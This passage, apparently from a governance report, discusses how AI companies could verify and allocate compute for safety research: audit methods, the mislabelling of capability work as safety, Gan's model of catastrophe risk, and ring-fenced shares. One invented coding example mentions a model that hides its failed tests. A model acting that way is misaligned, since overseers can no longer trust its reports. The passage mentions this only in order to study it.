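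Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors have two separate jobs, confirming that the compute they can see is allocated as claimed and confirming that the company isn't using other compute they can't see. For a safety team that wants to know whether it got its 5%, the first job matters more, because the team already knows what it received and needs a reliable total. But hidden capability compute would make that total too small and the team's percentage too large. If the company in the example did a third of its work on undeclared chips, a declared safety share of 6% would be only 4% of the true total.

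Auditors will find it easier to check a limit on capability research than a small guarantee for safety. Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all compute, auditors could still tell whether capability research takes 20% or 66%, but the error would be larger than the entire 4% in the example that includes safety research. A safety team therefore needs both the company-wide audit and records of its own jobs, so that it can compare them.

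The proposal is also new and untried. On the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how advanced AI may develop, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published it relatively quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

### Work that serves both safety and capability

Much alignment research also makes models more useful. In the invented coding case, the safety team wants to retrain a model with different rewards to learn why it hides failed tests. If the team succeeds, the next model will probably report its work more accurately and will also be a better product. A company could call those 12 training runs safety research, capability research or both, and whether it has met its commitment may depend on the label.

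Dean and Larsen count any job with a positive effect on capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also lean toward a broad definition. They consider it much worse to miss work that speeds up AI progress than to include some that doesn't. They also want a definition that still works when companies rename their activities to avoid it, and that reasonable experts would apply similarly. They note that calling everything an AI company does "capabilities" would meet those conditions but leave the company no way to put its remaining compute into safety.

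A strict rule strengthens a safety guarantee by stopping a company from filling the safety share with work it would have done anyway, but it would also exclude some of the best safety research. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the coding team's runs would probably count as capability work. A team that had to fill a quota might then replace them with a less useful experiment that had no product benefit, which would raise the company's published safety share.

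With a looser rule, the company can raise its safety share without giving the safety team anything. It could do this in several ways:

- A group renames a project. Training a model to follow instructions better, for instance, can pass as either alignment or product development.
- A team adds a safety test to a large training run and books the whole run as safety.
- The company counts tests that its own rules already require before a release.
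- Product engineers run their jobs through a safety researcher's account.
- The company moves capability work to an outside provider and leaves it out of the total. If a company uses 4% of its compute for safety and moves 20% of the total elsewhere, the safety share rises to 5% with no new safety work.

None of this requires a deliberate lie. A researcher may sincerely think her project helps with safety, and her manager has no reason to question a label that brings the company closer to its target. Dean and Larsen list the misclassification of capability work and the use of external compute among the attacks that worry them most, partly because people can carry them out without explicit deception.

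A detailed log makes several of these moves easier to spot. An auditor can use it to check whether a model trained in a "safety" run later became the basis of a product, and whether the person whose account started a job belongs to the safety team. It also helps if researchers state the purpose of a large job before it begins, and if the person who approves the label has no target to meet.

A company could also report mixed work separately. If it used 4% of its compute for safety-only work and 10% for mixed work, it would publish both figures and apply its commitment to the 4%. Giving mixed work half credit would produce a single figure of 9%, but people would soon argue over whether a given project deserved half or a quarter. Separate figures let readers decide how much credit mixed work deserves. They also make sudden changes easier to notice, such as mixed work falling by five points in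 the same quarter that safety-only work rises by five.

Westover and Sheffield propose ignoring activities that use very little compute, because misclassifying them hardly changes the total. This saves a safety team from arguing over how to classify a two-hour test on a small model when a few large training runs use most of the compute.

### Whether customers or capability research should give up the chips

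Extra compute for safety can come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to examine which source is better.

The model follows one company through a period in which its AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. This takes 18 months with the starting allocation of 50% of compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. A regulator chooses a new allocation to minimise the risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator must limit customers' loss of service, and no advance may arrive more than 12 months late.

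In the model, danger accumulates as the company's AI systems become more capable. The total is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At the starting allocation, H is about 1.39, so the probability is 75%. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion, but with diminishing returns. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

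If the compute comes from serving customers, capability research keeps its pace and customers get less service during the 18 months. If it comes from capability research, progress slows, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability arrives. Gan calculates that a given amount of compute reduces hazard 25% more when it comes from capability research. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that the company will no longer need for capability research once the period ends.

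So the comparison depends on how many of those chips can later serve customers:

| After the period ends | Customers' share of compute | Hazard cut per unit of lost service, if customers give up chips | The same, if capability research does | Better source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the freed chips can serve customers | 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| None of them can | 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

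Where the compute should come from depends on whether customers' later share is above or below 63.5%. Above that level, finishing on time is valuable enough to customers that they do better by giving up some compute now. Below it, capability research should contribute too. If the regulator lets customers lose more service overall, capability research should contribute a larger share, because each additional chip taken from customers hurts them more than the last.

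In Gan's main case, the regulator allows customers to lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months. At a constant rate, this lets safety's share of compute rise from 5% to almost 15%, while customers' share falls from 45% to about 35%. If the company also concentrates its safety compute early in the period, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the model starts with the lower probability. In both cases, the cumulative hazard falls by about half. Also allowing cuts to capability research would lower the 51% by less than one percentage point.

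These numbers follow from a set of assumptions, and Gan does not present them as estimates of real risk. The 75% and the 18 months come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumed the 50/5/45 split. Gan also reports that if capability research takes more than 64% of compute, it becomes the better source even when all the freed chips can serve customers. Anthropic may be above that level, because at least 73% of the compute spending in its 2026 accounts was for something other than serving paying customers. But not all of that is capability research, and elsewhere in the paper Gan allows that paying customers' share could be as high as 38%. That would leave 62% for everything else, and capability research could then no longer be the better source.

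The model's result on timing may be more useful to a safety team. Knowledge gained early reduces more of the danger still to come, so the ratio of safety's compute to customers' should be highest at the start. A schedule of 1, 2, 2 and 15 units departs from this in its last year, when safety's share of the fleet rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. The timing result also rests on Gan's assumption that learning depends on safety's share of compute rather than the amount, which means a team gains nothing from waiting for a larger fleet. When Gan lets part of the learning grow with the amount of compute, the case for using compute early becomes weaker, though the declining danger still favours it.

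Gan's comparison affects whom a safety team inside a company like OpenAI should ask for compute. If it is better to take compute from customers, the request has to reach the executives who divide compute between research and products. A team that asks only its head of research will compete with capability projects for compute, when the company might lose less by taking it from customers.

### Fixed shares and case-by-case requests

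A team with reserved compute can plan experiments that last longer than one budget round, and its researchers can spend less time writing requests. The team also keeps its compute when its sponsor leaves, if the new leaders honour the agreement. A fixed share is also easy to check. An auditor can compare the promised share, say 5%, with what the team received, but would struggle to judge whether a leader had a good reason to refuse a particular request.

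Case-by-case requests have some advantages over a fixed share of compute. Leaders can direct chips to the most promising work, and a team that has to justify each experiment will think harder about what it expects to learn. A fixed share may be too large in a quiet quarter and too small after a serious discovery, and leaders may treat it as a cap. Promising a share also gives them a much stronger incentive to stretch the definition of safety work to meet it.

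Gan offers some support for fixed shares. In the model, a regulator who commits to a constant allocation before knowing how well safety research works loses little compared with one who knows in advance, unless safety work also advances capability. In that case, learning how much it does so changes which allocations the regulator can choose. But Gan assumes that others can observe how the company uses its compute and enforce the allocation, and that the company has no aims of its own. Safety teams need written commitments largely because those conditions don't hold. The model therefore can't show how a fixed share would compare with requests to a leader who wants the chips for something else.

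Such leaders may have more reason to refuse in future. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to expand its research compute too, because the researchers have more ideas to test. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour, an additional chip then contributes about 46% more to progress (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46). Giving a chip to a safety team would therefore slow capability research more than before. AI helps safety researchers too, so their chips may also become more valuable, but leaders can measure the gain in capability more easily. If leaders agreed to a share in advance, the team would not have to justify its compute again every quarter.

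A company can combine the two arrangements by guaranteeing a modest share and letting the team request more. To avoid waste, the team could lend chips it doesn't need and get the time back later. Suppose the coding team has 500 ring-fenced chips, but each of its 12 training runs needs 1,000 chips for a week, so it can't do any of them. If it lends all its chips to other teams for 18 weeks, it is owed 9,000 chip-weeks. It can then add 1,500 chips to its own 500 for six weeks and complete all 12 runs. The agreement has to specify when the borrower must return the chips, or the team may have to sell the same issue again to get them back.

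If leaders won't agree to everything, a team should consider accepting a lower percentage in return for having it calculated on each year's fleet. In the example at the start of this section, 5% of each year's fleet comes to 200 units over four years, while the 20% pledge provides 80 units on its generous reading and 20 on its narrow one. But in the first two years, the 5% share provides only 20 units, against 40 from the generous reading of the pledge. A team that thinks the early years matter most could ask for 20% of the fleet in the first year and 5% of each year's fleet after that.
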